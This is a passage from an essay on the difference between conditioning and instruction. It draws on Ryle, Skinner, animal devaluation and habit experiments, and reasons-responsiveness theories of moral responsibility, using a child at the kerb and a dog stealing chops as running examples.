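Gilbert Ryle had drawn a similar line in the 1940s in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, which compares a circus seal with an army recruit. A trainer can drill, or "condition", the seal to perform complicated tricks without thought, much as a sergeant drills the recruit to march. But someone has to teach the recruit to shoot and read maps. He learns what mistakes are and how to correct them, and so, unlike the seal, becomes "a judge of his own performance". Ryle calls this teaching "training", although it is closer to instruction than to most of what animal trainers do.

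Ryle's *Concept of Mind* describes the results of the two processes as habit and skill. In mere habit, each performance replicates the one before, while in a skill each is modified by earlier ones. This doesn't quite fit operant conditioning, since Thorndike's cats escaped faster with practice and shaping works only because the pigeon keeps doing something slightly different. Ryle's distinction between meeting a standard and applying it is more useful. A well-regulated clock keeps good time without applying a standard to itself. The recruit who sees that his shot went left and allows for the wind is applying a standard, but a pigeon whose turns grow wider under shaping need not be.

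While Ryle concentrated on what the learner acquires, the American philosopher Israel Scheffler was more interested in how the teacher behaves. In *The Language of Education* (1960), he argued that teaching someone means submitting, at some points at least, to the pupil's independent judgement and demand for reasons. Teachers must also try to get pupils to believe things for the teachers' own reasons, as far as the pupils can grasp them. A teacher therefore runs a risk that a trainer handing out treats does not, which is that the pupil will find those reasons poor. Scheffler contrasted teaching with conditioning, propaganda and indoctrination, which try to change people without engaging their judgement.

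On Scheffler's account, nobody can teach a dog anything in the full sense, because a dog cannot demand reasons. Garthoff can agree that nobody can educate a dog and still hold that people instruct dogs. Bennett (1976), in *Teaching as Communication*, proposed adding empathic listening to Scheffler's conditions. Garthoff's attentive dog owner does something like this listening, even though the dog can't ask for reasons.

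Thomas Green placed conditioning, training, instructing and indoctrinating on a single scale, in that order, in "A Topology of the Teaching Concept" (1964). Conditioning and training shape what people do, while instructing and indoctrinating shape what they believe. Training and instructing, in the middle of the scale, call most on the learner's intelligence. Conditioning and indoctrinating are at opposite ends, but both call on it least and bypass the learner's judgement.

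Indoctrination is easy to mistake for instruction because an indoctrinated pupil may have plenty of arguments. Burtt (2007), who builds on Green's work, describes a teacher whose authority and control over what her class considers leave her students closed to contrary evidence. If she intends to indoctrinate them but is so incompetent that they see through the plan, she has only tried. In Ryle's terms, "indoctrinate" is an achievement verb, like "cure". "Instruct" can be one too, if we use it to mean that the learner has understood.

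### When instruction has succeeded

Instruction about what to do has succeeded when the lesson has brought about three things:

1. The learner grasps the point of doing it.
2. The learner extends it to new cases.
3. The learner stops when the reason lapses.

Suppose the mother wants to teach her daughter to stop at the kerb when she says "Wait". She could give the girl a sticker whenever she stops, and say nothing about why. Or she could stand at the kerb with her, watch the traffic, and explain that drivers may not see someone small and can't stop quickly. If the girl stops nine times out of ten after a month either way, the Bush–Mosteller rule would describe her identically in both cases, but differences should appear when something changes.

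| Situation | Taught with stickers alone | Taught what waiting is for |
|---|---|---|
| The usual kerb, and her mother says "Wait" | Stops | Stops |
| The stickers have run out for good | Stops less and less often | Still stops |
| A car park exit with no kerb, and nobody speaks | Probably walks on | Stops and looks |
| The usual road, closed to cars for a street party, and her mother says "Wait" from habit | Stops and expects a sticker | Points out that there are no cars |

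The distinction is less clear in real children. The girl with the stickers may work out for herself what the waiting is for, and so understand something her mother never taught her. Her mother could also give her stickers for stopping at car park exits and none for stopping on closed roads, until she behaved much as if she had understood. A learner's behaviour in a particular case is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the case is new to the learner, so anyone testing a trained learner needs to know what the training covered.

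**Grasping the point.** The learner has to grasp the real point of the lesson. Suppose the mother says that a monster under the kerb grabs children who don't wait. The girl may extend this lesson intelligently, by waiting at kerbs in a park where no car could go, and she may stop waiting once she decides that the monster is asleep. But she has learned nothing about traffic, and she might walk across a road that has no kerb without waiting. Scheffler's condition rules this lesson out as teaching, because the mother does not believe in the monster.

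Being able to state a point is neither necessary nor sufficient for grasping it. Ryle imagines a boy who learns chess by watching which moves other players accept. He makes only permitted moves and protests when his opponent cheats, but he can't state a single rule. Conversely, a skater may insist that the ice will bear while keeping to the edge and calling his children away from the middle. We would judge what he believes by where he skates. Ryle also distinguishes "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". Someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but can't use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village on the way, has the knowledge only in the museum sense. The same is true of a girl who chants "cars can't stop quickly" as she steps off the kerb.

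Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, draw attention to Ryle's view that learning means becoming prepared for "variable calls". A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. She should also be able to apply them to new cases, such as working out how many toes there are in a room of six people. For Ryle, picking something up by rote without trying is the "vanishing point" of learning, so he would not have accepted De Houwer and colleagues' broad definition, which covers any change produced by regularities in the environment.

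A single success is weak evidence of skill. In Ryle's example, a drunk chess player makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he would probably not repeat it in the same position, and if he can't say what threat he was facing. A soldier who hits the bull's eye by skill can do so again, or come close, when the wind strengthens or the target moves. Ryle thought that a modest number of varied performances would usually settle the question. They can also show that a learner has understood only part of a lesson. If the girl stops for cars but not for bicycles, she may understand that cars are dangerous but not why.

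**Stopping when the reason lapses.** A reason can outlast a reward. When the stickers run out, the girl who was taught with them gradually stops waiting, but the reason for waiting remains because the traffic is as dangerous as before. That reason lapses when the road closes to cars. Even then, a girl who understands it may keep waiting to please her mother, or because she thinks her mother has noticed something she hasn't. Waiting at a closed road is evidence against her understanding the reason only if she has no other reason to wait.

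This part of the test also catches the indoctrinated pupil, who goes on believing something after losing every argument for it.

A learner can understand a lesson and still ignore it. Ryle confesses that he often fills and lights his pipe while persuading himself to smoke less. If the girl knows about the cars but runs into the road after a ball anyway, she has understood the lesson without following it. Conditioning that left her running into the road as often as before would have failed. She may show her understanding in other ways, such as by shouting at her brother when he does the same thing. Ryle would say that she does not yet know how to behave, because he thinks people show this knowledge by behaving correctly. That may be true, but anyone deciding whether to scold her also needs to know whether she understood, because "She didn't understand about the cars" would have been a good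 excuse.

### Responding to a reason and recognising it as one

Guide-dog trainers teach dogs to disobey the command to go forward when a car is coming. If a dog does this even with unfamiliar vehicles and streets, and goes forward as soon as the danger has passed, it is responding to a reason, because its behaviour depends on a fact that counts in favour of staying put. But it need not think of the danger as counting in favour of anything. It can't wonder whether an owner who is late for a train might reasonably take a small risk.

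Recognising a consideration as a reason means taking it to count in favour of doing or believing something. Someone who can do this can usually also ask how much it counts, or whether it counts at all. Garthoff notes in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect* that Kant's moral theory bases the moral standing of human beings partly on this capacity to represent "reasons as reasons", along with the capacity to think of oneself as existing over time. A dog could respond to many reasons without having either capacity.

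Ryle has a well-known argument that people can act for a reason without first recognising it. Suppose that acting intelligently always required thinking of a suitable reason beforehand. People can do this thinking badly, as a man would if he were about to dive into a river to save someone and thought of a recipe. To think of the right reason, he would first have to think intelligently about which reasons to consider, and before that about how to choose among them, and so on without end, so he would never get into the water. Ryle concludes that people must be able to act intelligently without first consulting a reason or a rule.

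The philosopher Jason Stanley objects that this argument attacks a view nobody needs to hold. As Bäckström and Gustafsson explain, Stanley thinks that knowledge of a fact can guide an action without a separate act of stating the fact to oneself, so the regress never starts. Bäckström and Gustafsson reply that Ryle had a broader target, and that he rejected any theory that treats intelligence as an extra ingredient added to behaviour that is not itself intelligent. They also deny that he was reducing intelligence to patterns of behaviour, which many readers have supposed he was.

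We don't need to settle that dispute, because neither side thinks people must rehearse a reason before acting on it. So if responsibility requires recognising reasons, it must require the ability to do so, which people can have without using it before every act. This fits Smith's view that a person may be answerable for acting on reasons she never consciously considered.

The ability also comes in degrees. Ryle's recruit can judge his own performance by a standard, since he can see that his shot was a bad one. He may never have judged the standard itself by asking whether he should be shooting at all. Garthoff reserves education for learners who can ask that sort of question. A four-year-old can often tell that she or her brother has broken a rule some time before she can say whether the rule is a good one.

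Philosophers call someone reasons-responsive if they can recognise at least some reasons and act differently when those reasons differ. Which learners qualify depends on what "recognise" means. If it means only that the reason affects what the learner does, the guide dog may well qualify. If it means being able to question the standard, the dog does not qualify, and the girl may not either.

### Skinner's account of instructions

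Skinner thought he could explain instruction without any of these distinctions. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), he contrasted behaviour shaped by its consequences with rule-governed behaviour, which includes taking advice, heeding warnings and obeying laws. For Skinner, a rule is a stimulus that specifies what follows from doing something in a given situation. He held that people follow a rule because following similar rules has brought them rewards or spared them something unpleasant.

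On this account, the nephew leaves the chops alone because of his long history with notices. The girl stops at the kerb because heeding her mother has paid off before, and the explanation about drivers is one more description of what happens to people who step out. Skinner's theory explains some facts well, such as why children stop listening to a parent who never carries out a threat and why people trust a mechanic whose advice has worked. It also applies to people who follow instructions without understanding them. One of Skinner's examples is a rhyme that taught blacksmiths' apprentices how fast and how far to move the handle of a bellows. An apprentice could follow it for years without knowing how this affected the fire.

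In "Skinner Skinned" (1978), Daniel Dennett argued that new situations are a problem for Skinner's account. A man who has never been robbed before hands over his wallet at gunpoint. Nobody has reinforced him for doing that, so Skinner has to say that it belongs to a general kind of behaviour that people have reinforced. But handing over a wallet has little in common physically with the man's responses to other threats. The obvious similarity is that he understood each situation as a threat, and Skinner was trying to do without understanding. Noam Chomsky had raised a related complaint in his 1959 review of Skinner's book on language, arguing that words such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have a clear meaning in the laboratory but lose it when Skinner extends them to ordinary speech.

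Skinner could answer that new instructions are made of familiar parts, since the girl has heard "wait", "if", "see" and "car" many times. But "Wait if you see a car" and "See if you can wait in the car" use much the same words and call for different behaviour. To respond correctly, she has to take account of how the words fit together, and reinforcement for each word separately would not teach her to do this.

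Other behaviourists have kept part of the distinction that Skinner seemed to give up. In 1982 Robert Zettle and Steven Hayes separated "pliance", which is following a rule because other people reward compliance, from "tracking", which is following it because it has proved a good guide to how the world works. A girl who waits to please her mother is complying, but if she waits because warnings about traffic tend to be accurate, she is tracking. Tracking comes closer to responding to the reason for the rule, but she could also track the advice of someone she trusts without knowing the reason for it, as the apprentice might with his rhyme.

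Skinner may still be right about where the ability to follow instructions comes from. Parents do praise children for listening, and perhaps nobody would learn to listen otherwise. But how people acquire the ability is a separate question from what they can do once they have it. In Ryle's example, two boys give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket and the other by working it out. Their teacher may have praised them equally often, and both may owe everything they know about arithmetic to that praise, but only the boy who worked out the answer can do a sum he hasn't learned by heart.

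## How to test whether a trained learner responds to reasons

Ryle's teacher could tell his two boys apart by setting a sum that neither had learned by heart. A rat trained with food to press a lever poses a similar problem. It may press because it wants food and expects pressing to bring some, or, as Thorndike's law of effect suggests, because the lever gives it an urge to press. The training is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it what the rat learned. To find out, we have to change something after the training and watch what the rat does.

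Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on what result the learner expects and how much the learner wants that result. A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of how much the learner currently wants the result. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, mentions rats that knew a maze so well that they ran into the end wall when experimenters shortened an alley. People make a similar mistake when they go to sit where an armchair used to be.

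### Making the reward unattractive

Edward Tolman thought that animals act on expectations. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats ran through a maze nine times and found bran mash at the end. On the tenth run they found sunflower seeds, which they like less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than before, and more slowly than rats that had always found seeds.

This looks like disappointment, but the seeds might have changed the rats' behaviour directly, by being a poorer reward. That would not easily explain why they ran more slowly than the rats used to seeds. Still, a better test would make the animal want the reward less without giving it any new experience of what the act leads to. This is the idea of outcome devaluation, and de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

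1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, put the rat off the pellets, either by letting it eat as many as it likes or by giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them.
3. Return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses, but give it no pellets.

Researchers withhold the pellets in the third step because a rat that pressed and got food it now disliked could learn on the spot to press less, as the law of effect predicts. Without pellets, a rat that presses less from the start must be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that it no longer wants them. The Bush–Mosteller rule does not predict this early drop, because it leaves the probability of pressing unchanged until the rat presses again.

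Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments of this kind. Rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others, as a control group, an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever and got nothing for pressing, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group. A general loss of appetite could not explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

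Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the comparison within each animal in 1985. Their rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and one action earned sugar solution while the other earned pellets. After the researchers paired one of these foods with a mild toxin, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, but not on the other action. A rat could behave this way only if it had learned which action earned which food. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson got a similar result without making any rat ill. They let rats drink either a salty or a lemon-flavoured solution freely for an hour, and the rats then pressed less on the lever that had earned that flavour.

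A rat that goes on pressing is harder to interpret. In early experiments, Adams found no effect of devaluation. Blaisdell attributes this to the rats having had no contact with the food after the treatment meant to put them off it. A rat that has been ill but has not tasted the pellets since may not yet have discovered that it dislikes them. Someone using this test therefore needs to check separately that the learner no longer wants the reward, for example by offering it some.

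### Making the act pointless

The other standard test changes what the act achieves and leaves the reward as attractive as ever. Psychologists measure the relation between an act and a reward by the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward, if the learner acts) − P(reward, if it does not)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.6 in any second when it presses, and gets nothing when it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities, ΔP, is 0.6. In contingency degradation, the experimenter starts to deliver pellets with probability 0.6 in the seconds without a press as well, which reduces ΔP to zero. Food still follows a press as often as it did before, so the law of effect doesn't obviously predict that the rat will press less. But a rat that pressed in order to get food no longer has a reason to press.

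Rats press a lever less often when they get free food, and a 1986 experiment by Colwill and Rescorla suggests that this isn't just because they are busy eating. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then gave them one of the foods free. The rats performed the action that earned the free food less often and carried on with the other as before. If free food had merely distracted them, they should have performed both actions less often.

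Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails a test of this sort. Peter Holland played a tone before giving rats food, but withheld the food if they went to the food tray during the tone. The rats learned to go to the tray anyway, and lost meals by doing so. Their approach, which would have looked like an attempt to get food, seems to have been more like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs, which a signal for food triggers whether or not salivating does any good.

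Dickinson and Balleine turned the two tests into criteria for belief and desire. An act meets the belief criterion if it depends on the learner's knowledge that the act brings about the outcome. It meets the desire criterion if it also depends on how much the learner currently wants that outcome. Contingency degradation tests for belief, and devaluation for desire. But a rat can hardly pass the devaluation test without meeting the belief criterion as well, because no longer wanting the pellets would not affect its pressing if it had not learned that pressing brings them.

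A rat that meets both criteria presses for a reason in a modest sense, since pressing brings food, which counts in favour of pressing when the rat is hungry. Because the criteria concern only the animal's own ends, they don't test whether it could consider anything else about pressing, such as whether the food belongs to another rat.

### What long practice does

Dickinson and his colleagues also found that a rat's behaviour can stop meeting these criteria. After moderate training, rats press less for a food they have gone off, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct connection between the surroundings and the response until the surroundings alone trigger the pressing. Since the same animal could pass after one week and fail after several, we can use a devaluation test to judge a particular behaviour at a particular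 stage of training, but not the animal's general abilities.

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to train habits in people in the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues knew of only one published success, by Elizabeth Tricomi's group in 2009. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain abstract pictures. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it and went back to the keys. Those who had trained for three days were less likely to cut down on pressing for that snack.

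De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by extra training, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid electric shocks. A white shape on the left of a screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless the student pressed the left pedal within three quarters of a second. The right side worked the same way, and a shape in the middle meant that no shock would come. During training, 36 students saw each shape twice and 38 saw each shape 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the shock machine from one wrist and told the student. A student acting from habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but the longer training did not make this more likely.

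Another experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks, a third used rewards, and the last two repeated Tricomi's snack experiment. Her result suggested that 16 people would be enough to detect the effect, but small studies often exaggerate effects, so de Wit and colleagues used at least 24 in each group. It is therefore unlikely that all five experiments missed an effect as large as hers.

Devaluation may have been the wrong test for people, so Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed what the act achieved. Participants pressed keys to earn coins while a shape was on the screen. During training, pressing in any second brought coins with probability 0.6, and not pressing brought none. In the test, the probability for pressing stayed at 0.6, but the probability for not pressing rose to 0.9, so pressing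 now made coins less likely (ΔP went from 0.6 to −0.3). Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second could expect 72 rewards, while someone who never pressed could expect 108. The researchers had told participants that coins might come without pressing, but had not told them when the odds would change.

Fifty students completed the first experiment properly. Over three days they had 24 training blocks with one shape and 6 with another. When the odds changed, their average rate of pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second for the shape they had practised more, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other, a drop of 0.52 in both cases. The data favoured, by about seven to one, the hypothesis that extra practice made no difference. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice. Individual responses varied a good deal, because some participants noticed the change in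 the odds and others apparently did not.

Three days of practice may be too little. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition on habitual responding, and suggests that weeks or months may be needed. Its participants did report that the responses felt more automatic after more repetition. The paper also notes that researchers have not always replicated the effect of long training in rats.

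Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits if a devaluation procedure does not work properly. Someone told that her points are now worthless may keep collecting them because she enjoys a high score. De Wit and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by asking students afterwards how sure they had been that the disconnected wrist was safe. They also point out that a person may fail the test because of poor goal-directed control rather than a strong habit.

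Proving that someone has a habit does not settle whether they are responsible for it. A driver who turns towards her old office one morning may be acting purely from habit, but she can see that she has gone the wrong way and understand why it matters that her passenger will miss a train.

### Are reasoning and association rivals?

Papineau and Heyes, in *Rational or associative?*, think that the contrast between reasoning and merely forming associations is unclear and gets in the way of useful research. That is a reason not to conclude that an animal that passes a devaluation test is reasoning and one that fails has merely formed associations. They discuss a 1998 experiment in which Chana Akins and Thomas Zentall let Japanese quail watch a trained bird work a lever with its beak or its feet. Some quail saw the trained bird get food for this and others saw it get nothing. When given the lever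 themselves, the quail copied the method they had seen only if it had produced food.

Ordinary conditioning does not seem to explain the watching quail's behavior, because they had neither done anything nor received anything. A watching quail may have reasoned that pecking brought the other bird food, so pecking would bring it food too, and pecked because it wanted food. Or, since quail usually eat in company, the sight of another bird eating may have become rewarding in itself. If quail also have a blind tendency to copy, that sight could reward the tendency, and the quail would not need to represent food as a result of pecking.

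Papineau and Heyes proposed a devaluation test to decide between these explanations. The trained bird would get, for example, red food for pecking and green food for stepping. The watching bird would then eat its fill of one colour before trying the lever. If it had only acquired an urge to peck, its choice should not depend on which food it had eaten. If it had learned which food each action brings, it should avoid the action that brings the food it no longer wants.

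Nobody had done this experiment when they wrote, but they argue that even a pass would not show that quail reason. The bird might associate stepping with green food and also have a mechanism that suppresses stepping when it does not want green food. Dickinson himself had proposed a model like this. So devaluation can show whether an association includes the outcome, but it can't distinguish association from reasoning.

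Papineau and Heyes also doubt that there is a sharp difference to find. An animal that has learned that a certain act brings food in a certain place retains that information. If it then performs the act because it is hungry and in that place, it behaves much like a person who draws the practical conclusion. Evolution adds abilities piecemeal, so probably no animal can draw every inference that its knowledge supports, and none would count as "rational" if the word required that. They would rather ask which inferences an animal can make and what mechanism lets it make them.

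To judge a learner's responsibility, we would want to know whether it can connect what it does with what happens to somebody else, and whether that connection can affect what it does next. If a dog stole some chops, knowing that it is "rational" would not help us much.

### Telling people instead of training them

With people, a quicker way to find out whether understanding is involved is to tell them something. In 1937 Stuart Cook and Richard Harris told participants that a signal would come before an electric shock. The participants' skin then showed the usual signs of arousal at the signal, although they had never experienced the signal and the shock together. D. M. Colgan reported in 1970 that a conditioned response of this kind weakened when people were told that no more shocks would come. The students in Cambridge likewise needed only to hear that a wire was disconnected.

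Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, use evidence of this kind to argue that people learn by forming and reasoning about propositions. In the older theory, conditioning automatically creates a link between two mental representations, so that a tone brings a shock to mind. A proposition specifies how the two are related, for example that the tone signals the shock or that it prevents it, and it can be true or false. A person can therefore learn that the tone signals the shock by being told as well as from experience, and can stop believing it on hearing that the shock wires are disconnected. Mitchell and colleagues accept that unconscious processes of memory and perception contribute to this learning, but they deny that a separate system forms links.

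If they are right, a trainer who conditions an adult relies on the adult's understanding, whether he means to or not. The difference between conditioning and instruction would still matter, but in adults it would be a difference in what the teacher does. The trainer leaves the learner to work out what is going on, while the instructor explains it.

Their critics accept that people reason about what follows what but deny that this explains all human learning. McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014), in *Associations and Propositions*, point out that at least one animal, the sea slug *Aplysia*, certainly learns by links. Neuroscientists have traced its conditioning to changes in the connections between particular sensory and motor neurons. It would be surprising if other animals had lost this form of learning altogether, though that does not prove that people still have it.

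More direct evidence comes from an effect that Pierre Perruchet described in 1985. He played people a tone that was followed by a puff of air to the eye about half the time. After several puffs in a row, people expected another puff less, like gamblers who think a run of red must end, but they were more likely to blink at the tone. If their expectation caused the blink, they should have been less likely to blink.

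McLaren and colleagues also looked for learning that people had no chance to reason about. Their participants pressed a left or right key to match whichever of two circles filled in. Some participants had two clues to the next circle but were not aware of this. The last two positions predicted it two thirds of the time, and on half the trials a coloured square predicted it three quarters of the time. When people have two clues to the same event, they often learn less about one of them than if they'd had it alone. This competition between clues can be explained as reasoning about which clue deserves the credit, but McLaren and colleagues report that it also occurred in these participants, who did not know that either clue predicted anything.

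Other critics questioned whether the two theories conflict. *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009) argues that reasoning with propositions must depend on some underlying mechanism, and that a network of links is a plausible candidate. *The truth and value of theories of associative learning* (2009) accepts that the propositional approach has improved our understanding of learning but holds that models of link formation are still a useful source of ideas. Mitchell and colleagues defended their theory in a reply, *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*.

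The Perruchet effect makes it hard to believe that understanding explains every conditioned response, but the effects of instructions are at least as hard to explain without understanding. These findings are compatible, since blinking is not much like deciding to press a pedal. For judging responsibility, it matters more that instructions provide a useful test. If a response disappears when we tell the learner that the reason for it no longer holds, the learner's understanding was helping to maintain it. The test works only for learners that understand what we tell them, so a dog that keeps responding after we say the shocks are over may not have understood us.

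### Receptivity and reactivity

Philosophers use a test that covers a much wider range of reasons than food and shocks. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, defends a simple version, on which people are responsible for what they do if and only if they are reasons-responsive at the time. This explains why we hold healthy adults responsible but not small children, who are still developing the capacities to recognise and act on reasons.

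The best-known version of this test comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They begin with the process that actually led to the act, which they call the mechanism. It might be ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. They then imagine other situations in which the same process operates but the reasons are different, and ask which reasons the person would recognise and what the person would do. They call the capacity to recognise reasons receptivity and the capacity to act on them reactivity.

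They considered a strong requirement, that the person would do otherwise whenever there was sufficient reason to. This would excuse far too many people, since nobody who knowingly did wrong out of weakness would meet it. They also considered a weak one, that the person would do otherwise for a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. That would include people whose response to reasons makes no sense. Suppose a girl would leave the cake for a brother who had missed lunch, but not for one who had missed both lunch and dinner. She would meet the weak requirement, but we would wonder whether she understood why his hunger was a reason to leave the cake.

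Their own requirement, moderate reasons-responsiveness, treats the two capacities differently. Receptivity must be regular. The reasons that the person would recognise have to form a pattern that someone else could understand, the pattern has to be at least minimally in touch with reality, and it has to include some moral reasons. Reactivity can be weak. There need only be one possible situation in which the same process operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. (They add a condition about how the person came to have the process, which raises separate questions about history.)

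Fischer and Ravizza set a weaker requirement for reactivity to avoid excusing people who clearly see what they ought to do but rarely do it. They defended this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the example of Fred, whose fear of going outside is so severe that he has not left his house for ten years and will not even attend his daughter's wedding next door. But he would run outside if the house were on fire. It seems wrong to conclude that he could also have reacted to the wedding, or to blame him for missing it.

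Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a fire would set off a different process in Fred, so his running out would not be evidence about the process that kept him at home. This may be right, but then we need a way to tell when the process is the same, and they offer no general method. We can at least ask Fred what went through his mind. The problem is worse with an animal, because a sudden change in its behaviour may be our only evidence that a different process has taken over.

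### The dog and the chops again

A devaluation test varies a single reason, the value of a reward. In Fischer and Ravizza's test, we must vary several reasons and look for a pattern. The table gives predictions for how three imaginary dogs would treat the chops after a lot of shouting. The first is simply afraid of the counter. The second wants food, wants to avoid being shouted at, and knows that it gets shouted at only when its master is there. The third is like the second but also recognises that others have a claim to their dinner.

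| Situation | Afraid of the counter | Wants food and no shouting | Also recognises others' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and alone | Leaves the chops | Takes them | Leaves them |
| Full and alone | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| Hungry, with its master watching | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| Hungry, and its master gives the usual signal that it may eat | Leaves them | Takes them | Takes them |
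| The same signal, but another dog will go hungry | Leaves them | Takes them | Leaves them |

All three dogs leave the chops alone while the master is in the kitchen. When the master goes out, the dog that is only avoiding a shout eats them. When the master signals that the dogs may eat, the frightened dog still stays away, even though it now has good reason to eat. But permission alone does not distinguish a dog that respects its master's claim from one that has learned that the signal means no shouting, because permission changes both what will happen to the dog and what it is entitled to do.

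The dog that wants food and no shouting meets most of Fischer and Ravizza's standard. Its pattern of behaviour is understandable and grounded in reality, and the dog changes what it does when its reasons change. It would probably also pass both of the psychologists' tests. It falls short only because it doesn't respond to moral reasons. Shouting at this dog could make it steal more carefully without giving it any idea of what is wrong with stealing.

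In a real test, the situations would have to be new to the learner, as with the girl at the kerb. The dog's first response to each would be better evidence than its tenth, because it learns something from every trial. In the last situation, the first dog might leave the chops because the other dog growls or because it finds whining unpleasant. So the other dog would have to be out of sight and earshot, and the first dog would need to have already learned that eating the chops leaves the other without a meal.

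Suppose a dog left the chops even then. It would be responding to a result that affected only someone else, which none of the rats had to do. But it might be acting out of fondness, and we could test this by replacing its companion with a dog it disliked. If it then ate the chops without hesitation, its companion's dinner would have been just another thing it wanted, like the lemon-flavoured solution. People who recognise that someone has a claim to a meal can see that the claim holds whether or not they like that person.

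## Why blame needs a learner that can respond to reasons

A dog that steals chops only when its master is out has something in common with a guest who does the same. Both want the food and both want to avoid a scene, and shouting might cure either of them. The master may resent them equally. Many philosophers think he would be making a mistake about the dog, and their argument runs roughly like this:

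1. To resent someone is to take them to have failed to show regard that they owed, and to demand that regard from them.
2. Such a demand makes sense only if its target can recognise it as a reason and act on it.
3. An angry voice can change what a learner does even if the learner responds only to conditioning, but a learner of that kind cannot recognise the demand.
4. So resentment misrepresents a learner of that kind, however well the anger works.

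The argument gives a minimum requirement for blame, so a guest who can recognise the demand may still have an excuse, such as his host having told him to help himself. Philosophers disagree mostly about whether a demand needs a target that can recognise it, and what recognising it takes.

### Why it is not enough that anger works

A master who cares mainly about keeping his dinner might say that his anger is justified if it stops the theft. Strawson attributes a view like this to philosophers he calls optimists, and Schlick held a version of it. They think people would still be responsible for their actions if every action turned out to have a cause, because condemnation and punishment would still regulate behaviour.

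Strawson agrees that responsibility would survive, but not for that reason. An official who decides what to do with each offender by asking only what will change the offender's conduct is thinking in terms of policy, treatment and control, which all belong to the objective attitude. To condemn someone is to see him as a member of the moral community who has disregarded its demands. Because the official leaves out those demands, his grounds for doing something to the offender, however good, are not grounds for condemning him. Strawson also worries that only people in authority could follow the advice to see every offender this way, and that they would find it hard not to see other people this way too.

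According to Strawson, to make a demand on people is simply to be prone to resentment or indignation when they disregard it. If a man would feel nothing when his friends broke their promises to him, he may have hoped they would keep them, but he did not demand it.

Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, reports a related argument that people cannot decide to resent someone, just as they cannot decide to believe something. If a friend offers you a thousand pounds to believe that it is raining, you have a reason to want the belief, but the money is not evidence of rain. Likewise, if anger would keep the dog off the counter, that is a reason to sound angry, but it is not evidence that the dog disregarded anyone. Levy allows for a master who only sounds angry, noting that good results might justify expressing an attitude, or seeming to, even when nothing justifies having it.

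A recording of an angry voice might train a dog as well as a person who is really angry. But if a guest who has been rebuked discovers that his host felt no indignation and had learned the tone on a management course, he will probably stop feeling ashamed and feel manipulated instead. Strawson wrote that our practices "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them". He thought we cannot understand how blame works on people unless we remember that it expresses real attitudes.

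### Demands and the people who can receive them

Strawson observed that we suspend the demand for regard when we see someone as "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense". He said little about why this should matter, and later philosophers have given several explanations.

Gary Watson argues in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) that the reactive attitudes are incipient forms of communication. Anyone who resents another person is at least implicitly addressing a demand to them, and it makes no sense to address a demand to someone who can't understand it. Macnamara stresses in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* that Watson means this as a point about concepts. A demand can make sense even with no hope of success, as when a hostage demands that her kidnappers release her.

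R. Jay Wallace appealed to fairness in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He thinks that holding people to a demand involves a readiness to sanction them if they violate it. This would be unfair to people who lack what he calls the powers of reflective self-control, which are the abilities to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern their behaviour by them. A company would be similarly unfair if it fined its staff for breaking a rule written in a language none of them could read.

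Fairness explains why we should not punish such people, but it explains less well why we should not silently resent them. As Rudy-Hiller points out, a person can feel indignant, and even want the wrongdoer to suffer, without being inclined to act on it. An unfair response can also be accurate about its target. A teacher who criticises only one of two noisy pupils is unfair to that pupil, though everything she says about him may be true.

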